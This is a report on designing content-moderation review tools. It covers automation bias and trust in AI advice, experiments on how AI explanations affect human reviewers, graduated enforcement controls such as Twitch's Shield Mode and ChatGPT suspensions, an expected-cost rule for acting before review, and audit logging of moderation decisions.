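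Overwatch separated the verdict from the penalty. Reviewers saw the accused only as "The Suspect", with the other players' names and all text and voice chat hidden, while earlier convictions affected the length of the ban. A moderation tool can do the same by asking the operator to judge the conversation first, then showing only the sender's confirmed violations when the operator chooses the penalty. But the operator sometimes needs the record earlier. If the rule forbids contacting someone again after a warning, the warning is part of the evidence. And the recipient of message 24 will be at the bus stop in the morning, so if the operator thinks the message might be a real threat, they should see at once whether the sender has followed someone home before.

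## How explanations change an operator's judgement

The system's reason for a flag can sway an operator, as the sender's record can. If the screen shows message 24 flagged as an implied threat and gives the reason, the operator will probably read the chat with that in mind and decide faster. Whether they decide better depends on how often the system is right and whether the explanation leads them to check the flag or accept it unchecked.

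### What earlier research on automation predicts

Psychologists first studied this problem in factories and cockpits. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who gets the hardest cases but loses the routine practice that would have prepared them. Moderation now follows the same pattern, with software removing most of the obvious spam and people handling the disputes.

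Bainbridge doubted that people could supervise such a system well. Even a highly motivated person can't keep paying attention to a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A compulsory "I have read the conversation" box on a review screen would have the same weakness. She also noted that someone who has to act quickly can use only minimal information. Some plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, whereas a moderator starts each case without any such preparation and spends about 18 seconds on it.

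Advice from a computer can also add to an operator's work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with computer help, because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer too.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation *misuse* and neglect of it *disuse*. They wrote that false alarms commonly cause disuse, as in the cry-wolf effect described earlier, and that these false alarms often occur because designers ignore how rare a problem is when they balance false alarms against misses.

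A company can't fix both problems by raising or lowering its operators' trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) argues that trust should match what the system can do. In one of its examples, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours because they didn't notice that the navigation system had failed. In another, some paper mill workers rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An operator may therefore distrust a classifier and still follow it because 200 cases are waiting.

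They distinguish three ways in which trust can fail to match a system's ability. Poor *calibration* means trust is too high or too low for that ability. Poor *resolution* means trust barely changes when the ability changes a lot, as when an operator treats scores of 0.61 and 0.99 alike. Poor *specificity* means the operator doesn't distinguish between parts of the system. A classifier may be excellent at detecting slurs and bad at detecting veiled threats, and an operator who has watched it catch slurs all morning may also trust it on message 24. A single accuracy figure for the whole system would not prevent this.

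*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on complacency, which roughly means failing to check a system that usually works. The review found that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, that simple practice or training doesn't remove it, and that it occurs when several tasks compete for the operator's attention. A moderator with a long queue and a speed target works under these conditions.

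In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish wrong advice from missing advice. Labelling message 24 as a plan to meet a friend would be wrong advice, whereas advice would be missing if the evidence snippet left out message 11, in which the sender asks about the recipient's routine. An operator might notice the wrong label because it's on the screen, but nothing there prompts them to look for message 11.

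### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested how different kinds of AI help affect people's judgements. They used 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written in reply to real users. Participants recruited online, who weren't selected for fact-checking skill, judged whether each sentence was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had already rated each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as correct.

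An AI model did the same task by splitting each sentence into separate claims, searching the web, picking out quotations, reasoning about each claim and giving a verdict. Software checked that the quotations matched the search results word for word, although the sources could still be unreliable. The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. Taking the majority vote of five or six people raised their accuracy to 80.6% according to the main text, or 84.7% according to the appendix.

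The researchers then combined the model's answers with the people's by choosing between them for each sentence. The model was run on each sentence 50 times, and about 33 of the attempts passed a format check. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of attempts that agreed with that verdict. The system used the model's answer if its confidence was above 62%, and the people's majority vote otherwise.

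The 62% threshold sent 280 sentences, about one in seven, to people. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Combined accuracy across all the sentences was 89.3%, or about 30 more correct sentences than the AI alone. At the speed people worked in this round, that took about 61 hours of their time, or two hours for each extra correct sentence. The 89.3% may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result.

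Routing worked here because the AI was more accurate when it was more confident, and because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the hard sentences. In the multi-domain study described earlier, routing brought almost no gain.

### What the display changed

Next, the researchers tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They divided new participants into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without the AI, and the other nine each saw a different selection of its output. The results below are for the 280 sentences that the routing rule sends to people.

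| What people saw | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in that row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy.)

Only the search results and quotations produced a significant improvement overall. They helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped people more when the AI was right, but made their judgements much worse when it was wrong.

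The AI's verdict alone did no statistically significant harm, although the result was close to the usual cut-off. Over-reliance was clear only when the verdict came with either the AI's confidence or its evidence and reasoning.

The groups that saw confidence scores still followed the AI's wrong verdicts more than they should have. They did so even though its confidence was 62% or less on all 280 sentences and they had been told that they could read the score as the chance that the AI was right. The reason code proposed earlier for message 24 includes a much stronger warning, "about 1 in 20 flags in this range were real threats", but this experiment does not show that operators would act on it.

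General warnings didn't prevent over-reliance either. Participants saw an on-screen warning to be careful because the AI's output could mislead them, and were instructed to use it only as far as they thought it valid. In a related test, participants could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right. With this bonus, unaided people got 67.1% of the sentences that the AI misjudged right, compared with 61.4% without it, but people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still relied on it too much.

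Two other displays made little difference: search results without selected quotations (68.7% correct), and a "debate" that paired an AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate with one that it wasn't (64.9%). The debate was a weak test of the idea, because it was twice as long as any other display and the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue both sides. People may have ignored it.

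Every kind of help made people slower. Participants rated 25.2 sentences an hour in the unaided first round and 14.2 in this one, or about 2.4 and 4.2 minutes per sentence. Reading the AI's output explains only part of the extra time, because this round used only sentences for which the AI's confidence was lower, and those are probably harder.

### How much of the 91.3% came from the evidence

The second round had too few ratings per sentence for a majority vote, so the researchers tested the quotation display again with more people. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time on the 280 sentences, and their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. With these votes in the routing rule, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy, the study's best result.

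But anyone from the earlier rounds could take part again, and practice made a big difference. In a later round, people working without help were right on 74.1% of the same sentences, up from 67.3% and close to the 75.1% achieved with quotations. The 89.3% came from newcomers working alone and the 91.3% from a group that included experienced people who had help, so some of the improvement probably came from experience. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

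The later round compared the displays among people of similar experience. With routing and majority votes, the combined system was right 90.3% of the time when people had no help and 90.5% when they had quotations, a difference of about four sentences in 1,918. On the hard sentences, the full display with confidence scores now lowered individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

Professional operators have far more practice than anyone in the study. If they respond like the experienced participants, quotations may no longer improve their accuracy, and the AI's verdicts and reasoning may reduce it. This fits the Snapchat experiment fairly well, where tags made moderators faster without changing their accuracy. An operator who moves to a new rule or language may be more like a newcomer, so a company could give more evidence during training and less later.

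The model was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the sentences came from late 2023 and early 2024. A current fact-checker is probably more accurate, which would leave people with fewer, harder cases. But people might lose their advantage on those cases, and then there would be no point in routing anything to them.

### Arguments for and against several answers

Fact-checkers in the DeepMind study chose between two labels, "accurate" and "inaccurate". An operator often has to decide which of several rules applies, and the system's suggestion may be only slightly wrong. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with 450 people in Germany, who were ordinary users rather than moderators. They reported illegal posts on an imitation social network, using a form modelled on Facebook's.

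Each person saw ten harmless posts and two illegal ones, and had to choose the part of German law that an illegal post broke. The cases involved banned symbols, public calls to commit crimes, incitement to hatred and illegal drug sales. One group of 150 worked without AI. Another group saw one category already highlighted, with a short rationale. The last group saw arguments for and against several categories, with none selected in advance. Everyone with AI help received correct advice on one illegal post and deliberately wrong advice on the other.

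| | One recommendation with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

Compared with a single recommendation, the arguments raised accuracy by 28 percentage points when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, they may have lowered accuracy slightly, but the difference was too small to be reliable. The arguments also took 32 seconds longer, a difference of borderline statistical significance. If both accuracy estimates are correct, the single recommendation gives more correct answers only when the AI is right more than about 86% of the time.

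The AI's wrong suggestions misled people most when they were close to the correct category, for example if it suggested incitement to crime when the post was incitement to hatred. People more easily rejected a completely irrelevant category, such as one about private photographs. The AI's arguments were most persuasive for the close categories, probably because a rationale for a nearby category is mostly true and gives the reader little reason to look further.

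On the posts where the AI was wrong, Sekwenz and colleagues' arguments gave the wrong category stronger support and played down its competitors, but people still did well. That may be because they read the arguments critically, or because nobody had selected an answer for them. The experiment changed both the arguments and the highlighting at once, so we can't tell which mattered. It would be worth first testing the effect of removing the highlighted answer and adding nothing.

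Participants also had to justify their reports. Two trained coders rated each justification on its coverage of the legal requirements, the proportionality and depth of its reasoning, and its overall quality. Neither kind of AI help made a reliable difference to these ratings. People who choose the right rule more often therefore don't necessarily explain their choice better, and a company that needs good written reasons from operators will have to ask for the missing parts directly.

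The arguments also did not make people's responses milder. When the AI suggested a rule that was too broad, 91.7% of those who saw the arguments chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 81.5% of those who saw a single recommendation, though this difference could be due to chance.

Both of the posts that counted were illegal, so the experiment tested only whether people could pick the right category. Operators working the looser queue spend most of their time clearing innocent senders, and the experiment didn't test whether the arguments would help with that.

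A study outside moderation suggests that arguments on both sides could make that worse. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, asked people to rate the plausibility of right and wrong answers to common-sense questions from 1 to 5. On questions about social situations, without arguments, people rated the right answers 1.76 points higher than the wrong ones on average. With an AI-written argument for each answer and another against it, the gap shrank to 0.97. On general questions, it fell from 1.94 to 1.46. Most of the change came from lower ratings for right answers.

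People already knew most of these answers, so the arguments mostly gave them reasons to doubt something obvious. An operator could similarly start to doubt a plainly friendly message if the screen shows a decent argument that it's a threat. Two-sided arguments seem more useful when several answers are plausible to begin with.

### Wrong scores in a child-welfare office

In these experiments, participants had little to lose by following a bad suggestion. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied professionals whose decisions had serious consequences. Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool gives them a risk score for each report, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong for a time.

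The workers didn't know which scores were wrong, but they were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation in those cases, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

They had other information, including the caller's account and the family's records, so a score that didn't fit the rest of the case could make them suspicious. A moderator who sees only message 24 and a score of 0.71 has nothing to compare the score with, which is another reason to show the conversation.

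In this study, a score was "wrong" if it differed from the one the tool should have calculated. Even a correctly calculated score can mislead about the child. The researchers also didn't choose at random which cases got a wrong score, so those cases may have differed in other ways. Still, the study shows that experienced people don't inevitably defer to a number. The call workers saw a score without a written argument for it, and a fluent explanation might have removed some of their doubts.

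The wider evidence gives companies little reason to assume that a person working with an AI will outperform either one alone. In Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, the combinations did better on average than people alone but worse than the better of the person and the AI. They tended to lose accuracy on decisions and gain on creative tasks. They were also more likely to outperform both when people were better than the AI to begin with. Routing is meant to create that situation by giving people only the cases where they have the advantage. Jain and colleagues also conclude from this review that AI help works better when the AI does part of a task rather than all of it. An AI that only finds the relevant messages would fit this pattern.

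### Do explanations help people check, or persuade them?

The best argument for explanations is that checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. Checking whether a line drawn through a maze reaches the exit, for example, takes less effort than solving the maze. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this with mazes and found that explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation easy to check. On this view, over-reliance is partly a sensible way to save effort, so a company can reduce it by making answers easier to check. More generally, slides published by NASA propose that although greater automation brings bigger benefits when it works and bigger problems when it fails, transparency can reduce the problems without giving up the benefits.

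An operator can check the explanation "The recipient asked to be left alone in message 17" in a second or two by opening the message. "The sender is trying to frighten the recipient" takes longer to check, because the operator has to read the conversation and form a view, which is the task itself. The machine-written explanations in the BiasX experiment were often of this second kind, and accuracy didn't improve overall.

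The argument against explanations is that they persuade people whether or not the answer is right. In a fairly direct sign of this, Palta and colleagues found that an AI-written argument for a wrong answer raised its rating by almost half a point, while an argument against a right answer lowered its rating by more than a point. The arguments contained no new evidence about the question, so the wording alone changed people's minds. Oddly, arguments for right answers also lowered those answers' ratings. The researchers suggest that a laboured defence of something obvious makes it sound less certain.

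The DeepMind results partly support both sides. People used the quotations well, which fits the checking argument. But the full display showed the same quotations alongside the reasoning that cited them, so checking was just as easy, and people still followed the wrong verdicts. Easy checks therefore don't seem to be enough if the screen also shows an answer, perhaps because people who have an answer no longer feel they need to check.

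The full display raised accuracy by almost 15 points when the AI was right, so explanations do not only mislead. If the accuracies in the table stayed the same, the full display would beat the quotations alone once the AI was right on more than about 74% of the cases that people see. A company whose flags are right nine times in ten might therefore do well with full explanations. In the looser queue, where one flag in twelve is right, most of these explanations would support incorrect flags.

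Routing makes this more likely to be a problem, because software that handles the high-confidence cases leaves operators with the ones where its explanations are least reliable. A test on all flagged content could therefore make an explanation look helpful even if it harms decisions on the cases operators review.

### Choosing a remedy

The table shows roughly how much time each remedy below takes per flag and for all 10,890 daily flags in the looser queue, which already need about 54 hours of review.

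| Remedy | Extra time per flag | Extra time per day | Best used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator judges first | 5 seconds (assumed) | 15 hours | Cases where a wrong suggestion could do serious harm |
| Evidence before verdict | Up to 10 seconds for three short messages | 30 hours | Rules that depend on context |
| Arguments for and against | 32 seconds | 97 hours | Close choices between rules with different consequences |
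| Second reviewer, and a third if they disagree | About 25 seconds | 75 hours | Penalties that are hard to reverse |

The 32 seconds come from the reporting experiment, where people worked much more slowly than moderators do, so the figure for a professional could be quite different.

The company can have operators record their own answer before the screen shows the system's. Jain and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showing that this kind of step can reduce over-reliance on the system. Participants disliked the designs that reduced it most, so operators may look for ways round the step, such as clicking any answer to reveal the system's. To save time, the company can show the system's reason, and the messages that might settle the matter, only when the two answers differ. Operators who have committed to an answer may also defend it, and so rely on the system too little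 instead of too much.

Operators who judge a message before seeing the system's assessment still know it was flagged, because every message in the queue was. A company could weaken this signal by mixing in some unflagged messages, though each one adds 18 seconds of work. That might make sense for a small share of cases, but hardly for all of them.

Showing the evidence before the verdict is the easiest change to make and the one the DeepMind experiments support best. It requires changing the reason code for message 24. The operator still has to know which rule to consider, so the screen can phrase the code as a question, such as "Is this an implied threat (3.2)? Read from message 9." The score, severity and suggested action can appear after the operator has answered. For an open slur, the order hardly matters because the operator can take in the evidence at a glance.

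Showing operators arguments for and against would add nearly 97 hours a day across the whole queue, which no company would accept for spam. For 100 difficult cases a day, it would add about 53 minutes. The arguments suit decisions such as whether a post is harassment or a threat, where one leads to a warning and the other to a suspension. The reporting experiment found a 28-point gain, but it compared the arguments with a highlighted recommendation and not with having no help at all, so a company that doesn't show a recommendation now shouldn't expect the same gain.

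A second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 37.5% of cases, and if a third such reviewer decides those cases, the final decision will be right about 84% of the time. A majority vote of five such reviewers would be right about 90% of the time. In DeepMind's first round, majority votes of five or six people were right 80.6% or 84.7% of the time, depending on which of the paper's figures is correct, so people seem to share some errors.

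Reviewers who see the same wrong explanation are likely to share more errors, so the second reviewer should see neither the first one's decision nor the AI's verdict. A company can also require two reviewers to agree before it imposes a penalty. With the same assumptions, this lowers the chance of punishing an innocent sender from 25% to about 6%, but it also lowers the chance of acting on a real violation from 75% to 56%. That trade-off could be reasonable for permanent account closures but bad for urgent threats.

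None of these remedies gives operators practice at judging cases unaided. Bainbridge suggested that plant operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. A moderation company could similarly have operators review cases for 20 minutes a shift with no tags, quotations or verdicts from the system. They would get through fewer cases but keep up the skill they need when the system is wrong.

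For message 24, the operator could read turns 9 to 24 to answer the question about an implied threat, record the answer, and only then see the 0.71. If the operator wanted to close the sender's account permanently, a colleague could first read the same turns without seeing the operator's answer, which would take about 40 seconds. The operator shouldn't have to wait for the colleague before muting the sender for the night, because a mute is easy to undo.

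## Controls that act within seconds

An operator can permanently ban an account as quickly as they can mute it, but a mistaken ban does much more damage. Most services have several controls that are more severe than a mute and less severe than a permanent ban.

### From hiding a message to banning an account

The table runs roughly from the mildest control to the most severe.

| Control | What it stops | What an undo can't restore |
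|---|---|---|
| Hide a message | Other people seeing one message | Its moment in a live conversation |
| Hold a message for review | One message reaching anyone until somebody approves it | The time lost |
| Slow or lock a chat | Everyone in the chat posting quickly, or at all | Whatever people would have written |
| Mute an account | One person posting, though they can still read | Whatever that person would have written |
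| End an AI session | One conversation with a chatbot | Unfinished work, if the user can't reopen the chat |
| Suspend an account | One person using the service for a set time | Missed deadlines and days already paid for |
| Ban an account | One person using the service, with no end date | Stored history, if the company has deleted it |

The order is approximate. Locking a chat of 5,000 people for ten minutes may do more total harm than muting one of them for a day, and hiding a message is mild unless the message was a call for help.

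Chatbot companies also have some controls milder than ending a session. OpenAI's EU transparency report for 2024 lists disabling the link to a shared conversation and preventing a user from sharing a conversation. Both keep a harmful conversation from spreading without taking the chatbot away from the user. According to the report, OpenAI closes accounts for egregious violations, such as uploading child sexual abuse material, and for repeated uploads of other prohibited content.

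### Twitch's emergency button

In a *hate raid* on the live-streaming service Twitch, many accounts flood a streamer's chat with abuse. Changing the chat's settings one by one would take too long, so Twitch introduced Shield Mode in late 2022. Streamers choose a set of strict settings in advance, and they or their moderators can turn them all on with one button, according to The Mercury (2022). Prima Games' *How to Use Twitch Shield Mode* says the same click clears the chat. The settings can include a delay before messages appear, slow mode, and a ban on messages from anyone who has never chatted in the channel.

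The streamer makes most of the decisions in advance, on a quiet day, and later only has to decide whether a raid is happening.

When someone turns Shield Mode off, the channel goes back to its earlier settings. This addresses a problem described by Total Gaming Network: streamers tended to leave strict settings on permanently after a raid, which could stop their communities from growing. But somebody still has to remember to turn Shield Mode off. A "timeout" on Discord, a chat service, stops a member from posting for between a minute and a week, then ends by itself. Discord's moderators can also pause invitations and direct messages for up to a day during a raid.

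A more drastic option in Shield Mode lets moderators enter a phrase and "mass ban all users who recently used those words in chat", according to a Twitch statement quoted in LevelUp's *Twitch brings the new Shield Mode feature to prevent hate raids*. The list of phrases clears when Shield Mode ends, so nobody gets banned for using one innocently a week later, according to We Got This Covered's *What Does Shield Mode Do on Twitch?*. During the raid, though, the option could ban regulars who repeated the phrase to ask what was going on. Moderators can review and reverse the bans, according to PC Gamer's *Twitch battles hate raids with new emergency 'Shield Mode'*, but a regular unbanned the next day will have missed the rest of the stream.

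### How OpenAI ends chats and suspends accounts

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced new measures for users who ask ChatGPT for sexual material involving children. Business Standard reports that ChatGPT will remove the flagged conversation, pause the user's access for 24 hours, and show a warning that explains the harm and directs the user to specialist help. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*, which draws on OpenAI's help pages, reports instead that ChatGPT stops the conversation, but that a suspension follows only in some cases and has no standard length.

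Either version is milder than what OpenAI described in an earlier post, where it said that it reported every instance of such material, including requests, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and immediately banned the accounts. OpenAI may have softened its response to some requests, or it may now use the pause for cases it would previously have left alone. A day's pause harms an innocent user less than a ban does, so a company can reasonably impose it on weaker evidence.

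The flagged chat disappears from the user's history, and the user can't reopen it, even to prepare an appeal. OpenAI sends an email with the reason for the suspension, its length and a link for appeals. An appeal doesn't restore access automatically, so an innocent user will serve a 24-hour suspension in full unless OpenAI answers within the day. The measures cover personal accounts on the web and mobile apps, but not yet business and school workspaces, voice mode, the desktop apps or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

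OpenAI had announced a similar control for violence on 30 October and planned to introduce it within weeks. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the user appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. A user whose chat is ended once seems to be free to start another. OpenAI's help page on account restrictions already links to guidance for people whose chats it has ended for this reason.

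Ending the chat stops the chatbot from reinforcing a user's fixation. It also cuts off someone the chatbot might have persuaded to get help, and who may move to another company's service. Figures on ended chats and later appeals would help outsiders judge how often OpenAI gets this wrong. But Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company hasn't committed to publishing how many chats it ends automatically or how many accounts it bans.

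### When to act before anyone has reviewed the flag

Suppose someone posts what looks like a stranger's home address, and no reviewer will be free for ten hours. Let *p* be the chance that the flag is right, *L* the harm that acting now would prevent during the wait, and *C* the cost of acting wrongly. Acting now has an average benefit of p × L, because it prevents harm only if the flag is right. It has an average cost of (1 − p) × C, because an innocent user suffers only if the flag is wrong. The company should act before review if

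p × L > (1 − p) × C

Suppose a flag has a 30% chance of being right (p = 0.3), and acting on a correct flag prevents 50 units of harm (L = 50), in whatever units the company uses. The expected benefit of acting is then 0.3 × 50 = 15. Holding the post until a reviewer sees it does little harm if the flag is wrong, say C = 2. The expected harm is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, which is less than 15, so the company should hold the post. Permanently banning the user might have C = 60, which makes the expected harm 42, so the company shouldn't ban the user yet.

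The same formula gives the lowest chance at which a control is better than doing nothing, C ÷ (C + L), which is about 4% for the hold and 55% for the ban. Because the comparison is only with doing nothing, a 55% chance wouldn't make the ban a good choice. A hold hides the address for those ten hours as well as a ban would, and does less harm when the flag is wrong. A stronger control makes sense before review only if it prevents something the milder one can't, such as the user posting the address again, and a short suspension would prevent that too.

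L depends on how long the wait is. If the harm builds up evenly and a reviewer will be free in one minute instead of ten hours, L falls from 50 to less than 0.1, and the company should let the reviewer decide. C depends on how long the control lasts. If a mistaken hold costs 2 a day and nobody lifts it for three weeks, C rises to 42 and the average cost to 29.4, almost twice the benefit.

The rule leaves out any damage the control does when the flag is right. A muted blackmailer, for example, learns that somebody has noticed and may publish the pictures in revenge. The rule also needs a real probability, not a raw score, as does the formula for ordering the queue.

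Another weakness of the rule is that it treats each hold as if it were the only one, which matters when a company applies it to every flag. In the looser queue, where one flag in twelve is right, the same values of L and C favour holding all 10,890 flagged messages a day, of which 9,990 are harmless. If the classifier misreads the slang of one group of players, the company will keep holding the same people's messages, and the tenth mistaken hold will probably annoy them more than the first. The company can partly correct for this by raising C for users whose messages it has wrongly held before.

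### What belongs beside the button

An operator who has two seconds to act will read only the text next to the button. For a control that stops the sender of message 24 from contacting the recipient, that text could be the following.

| Beside the button | Example | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The sender of message 24 | Muting the recipient |
| Scope | All contact with this recipient | Silencing someone across the whole game |
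| Expiry | Ends at 9 pm tomorrow | A block that everyone forgets |
| Undo | Restores the earlier settings | Leaving a mistake in place because fixing it looks difficult |
| Who gets a notice | The sender, immediately | Alerting somebody by accident |

The button should name the action, as in "Block contact until 9 pm tomorrow", since "Take action" is too vague. The full policy clause, the wording of the notice and earlier actions in the case can be one click away. The harsher controls can be one click away too, which makes the mild one the easiest to choose.

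Notices belong beside the button because nobody can take them back. Since July 2026, OpenAI has told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* describes an example in which the parent first gets an alert about an "important update" and can then open a longer message with the reason. If the deactivation was a mistake, OpenAI can restore the account, but the parent has already read that their child broke a rule on acts of violence. For less urgent actions, the tool could wait a minute before sending a notice, so that an operator who immediately sees a mistake can undo the action first.

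An undo should reverse only the operator's own action. If two operators mute the same account for different reasons and one undoes their mute, the other mute should stay in place. The same applies when one mute expires.

The tool also needs a rule for cases that are still in the queue when their restrictions are due to expire. Extending the restriction automatically would turn a temporary measure into a permanent one whenever the queue was long. It would be better for the tool to move the case to the front of the queue an hour before the restriction ends. An operator can then extend the restriction by giving a written reason; otherwise it expires.

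### Confirmation and second opinions

An "Are you sure?" box that appears before every action gives little protection against hasty clicks. If an operator takes 200 actions a day and two of them are mistakes, the right answer is "Yes" 198 times, and the operator soon learns to click it without reading. This is the cry-wolf effect again. The box would also slow down urgent cases.

Hiding a message or muting someone for an hour therefore shouldn't need confirmation. An undo button works better because it adds no extra step in the 198 cases where the operator was right. Confirmation makes sense for rare actions that are hard to reverse, and the box should say specifically what the action will do. "This will ban 312 accounts, 40 of them more than a year old" could make a moderator stop and look, especially if the box also shows some of the messages.

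Permanent bans, action against many accounts at once, and the closure of an account that a whole organisation uses should need a second person's approval. According to Business Today, OpenAI permanently closes accounts over repeated requests for child abuse material only after a separate review. This requirement is dangerous if nothing can happen until the second person arrives, so an operator working alone at night should be able to suspend the account for a few hours and leave the decision about a ban to a colleague on the day shift.

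### How quick controls go wrong

A control can act on the wrong person. In *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes losing access after building a moderation bot that ran through ChatGPT. The bot's instructions told it to delete sexual content involving children, and the user suspects that OpenAI's filter mistook those instructions for a violation. Nobody has confirmed this, but it is plausible because a rule against abuse and a request for abuse share many words. In a two-person chat, the simplest such mistake is muting the person who complained. The operator is less likely to do this if the button shows the target's last message.

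An action can have the correct target and still be too wide in scope. OpenAI deactivated the account of Real America's Voice, a conservative American television network, for "Election Interference", according to RedState's *So It Begins* (2026). RedState is a partisan outlet, and its report relies largely on the network. The network's staff used ChatGPT for research, graphics and coding, so they lost the tool for all of that work at once. The network said it had received no warning, and the email named the rule but not the activity that had broken it. OpenAI later restored the account, called the deactivation a mistake and apologised.

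Operators can also default to the strongest control. A ban closes the case, whereas a mute expires and may bring the case back, so an operator with a target for closed cases has a reason to ban. The company can remove that reason by counting a mute and any later review as one piece of work. The Russian-language article *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026) collects complaints from ChatGPT users who say they lost their accounts without warning, along with their chats, notes and the chatbot's memories of them. One user says OpenAI automatically rejected two appeals, one of them in about a minute. How many of these bans were errors is unknown. But if an appeal takes a minute and repeats the original check, the company should treat the ban as irreversible when it estimates C.

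A faulty rule does the most damage when it acts on many accounts. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, another forum post, a user claims that a fault on 5 June 2026 deactivated a large number of OpenAI accounts, and that many of the owners had already received an apology and got their accounts back. The only confirmation from OpenAI would be those emails, which the post describes but doesn't reproduce. The scale is plausible, though. If the game company let its classifier ban people at the looser setting, it could ban up to 9,990 innocent players on the first day.

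Before turning on a new rule, a company can run it on yesterday's messages without acting on them and have someone read a sample of what it would have flagged. It can also set a limit so that a rule stops banning people if it suddenly bans ten times as many as usual. A real raid would trigger the limit too, so the rule should then hold messages instead of doing nothing. The company also needs a way to undo everything one version of a rule has done, so the audit log must record the version with each action.

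### A control for message 24

Hiding message 24 would come too late to help, and the recipient may want to show it to a parent. Muting the sender across the whole game would also stop them from talking to their other friends, who have no part in this. Blocking all contact between the sender and the recipient, including voice chat and game invitations, is the smallest control that helps.

Suppose the block would prevent 10 points of harm from further frightening messages if the threat is real, and cause 1 point of harm if the two players are friends. Before anyone has read the chat, the chance of a real threat is about 1 in 20, so the block would prevent 0.5 points of harm on average and cause 0.95, and the software shouldn't impose it by itself. If the operator reads turns 9 to 24 and raises the chance to 0.3, the block would prevent 3 points and cause 0.7, and the operator should impose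 it. A permanent ban, which would cause 60 points of harm if the players are friends, would still cause 42 on average and add little protection for the recipient.

The block should last until nine the next evening. If it ended overnight, the sender could write again just before the bus arrived. The notice to the sender should say that an automated system flagged the message. This is true, and it gives the sender less reason to blame the recipient when they meet.

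No control in the game can keep the sender away from the bus stop. The 10 points cover only what the sender might write. The harm someone might do in person is far greater, so the operator should escalate the case as soon as the block is in place.

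## Keeping a record from which a decision can be replayed

At about 9 p.m. on 14 October 2026, the operator blocks the sender of message 24 from contacting the recipient for a day. In January the sender appeals, saying the two are friends and were joking. By then the operator has reviewed thousands of other cases, the recipient may have deleted the message "leave me alone", and the company may have replaced its classifier. Whoever handles the appeal can judge the decision only from what the company stored in October.

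### Why the log needs its own screen

| | Quick controls | Audit log |
|---|---|---|
| Main user | The operator handling the flag | Appeal reviewers, auditors and engineers |
| Time available | Seconds | Minutes for an appeal, weeks for an audit |
| Detail | Target, scope, expiry, undo, notice | What the system did and what the operator saw |
| What may be changed | The operator can undo or extend an action | Nothing; a correction is a new entry |
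| Who may see it | Operators on shift | A few people, who give a reason each time |
| How long it lasts | Until the restriction ends | Months or years, though the private text goes first |

A single screen would work badly for both live moderation and later review. An operator with two seconds to stop a raid would have to find the mute button among version numbers and timestamps, but an appeal reviewer would need those details if the designer removed them. The record also has to preserve past states, which a control panel replaces with the current one. Once a block expires, the panel lists the sender as unrestricted, which is what the next operator needs, but an auditor would find no trace of the block. If undoing an action also erased it from the record, operators could hide their mistakes by undoing them.

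The software assigns a case number when it raises the flag and copies it to the operator's decision, the block on the game server, the notice to the sender and any appeal. Without a shared number, somebody has to match these records by account and time, which is unreliable if the same two players produced four flags in one evening. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which an AI system sends emails for a firm and a person has to approve them. The system's record of one email has no number linking it to an approval, and the firm has lost its approvals log for the hour the email was sent, so nobody can establish whether a person approved it.

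### The log entry for message 24

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | 58213 |
| Content as it stood | "see you at the bus stop tomorrow", sent 20:31:07, never edited |
| History as displayed | Messages 9 to 24 in full; 25 to 30 available but not opened |
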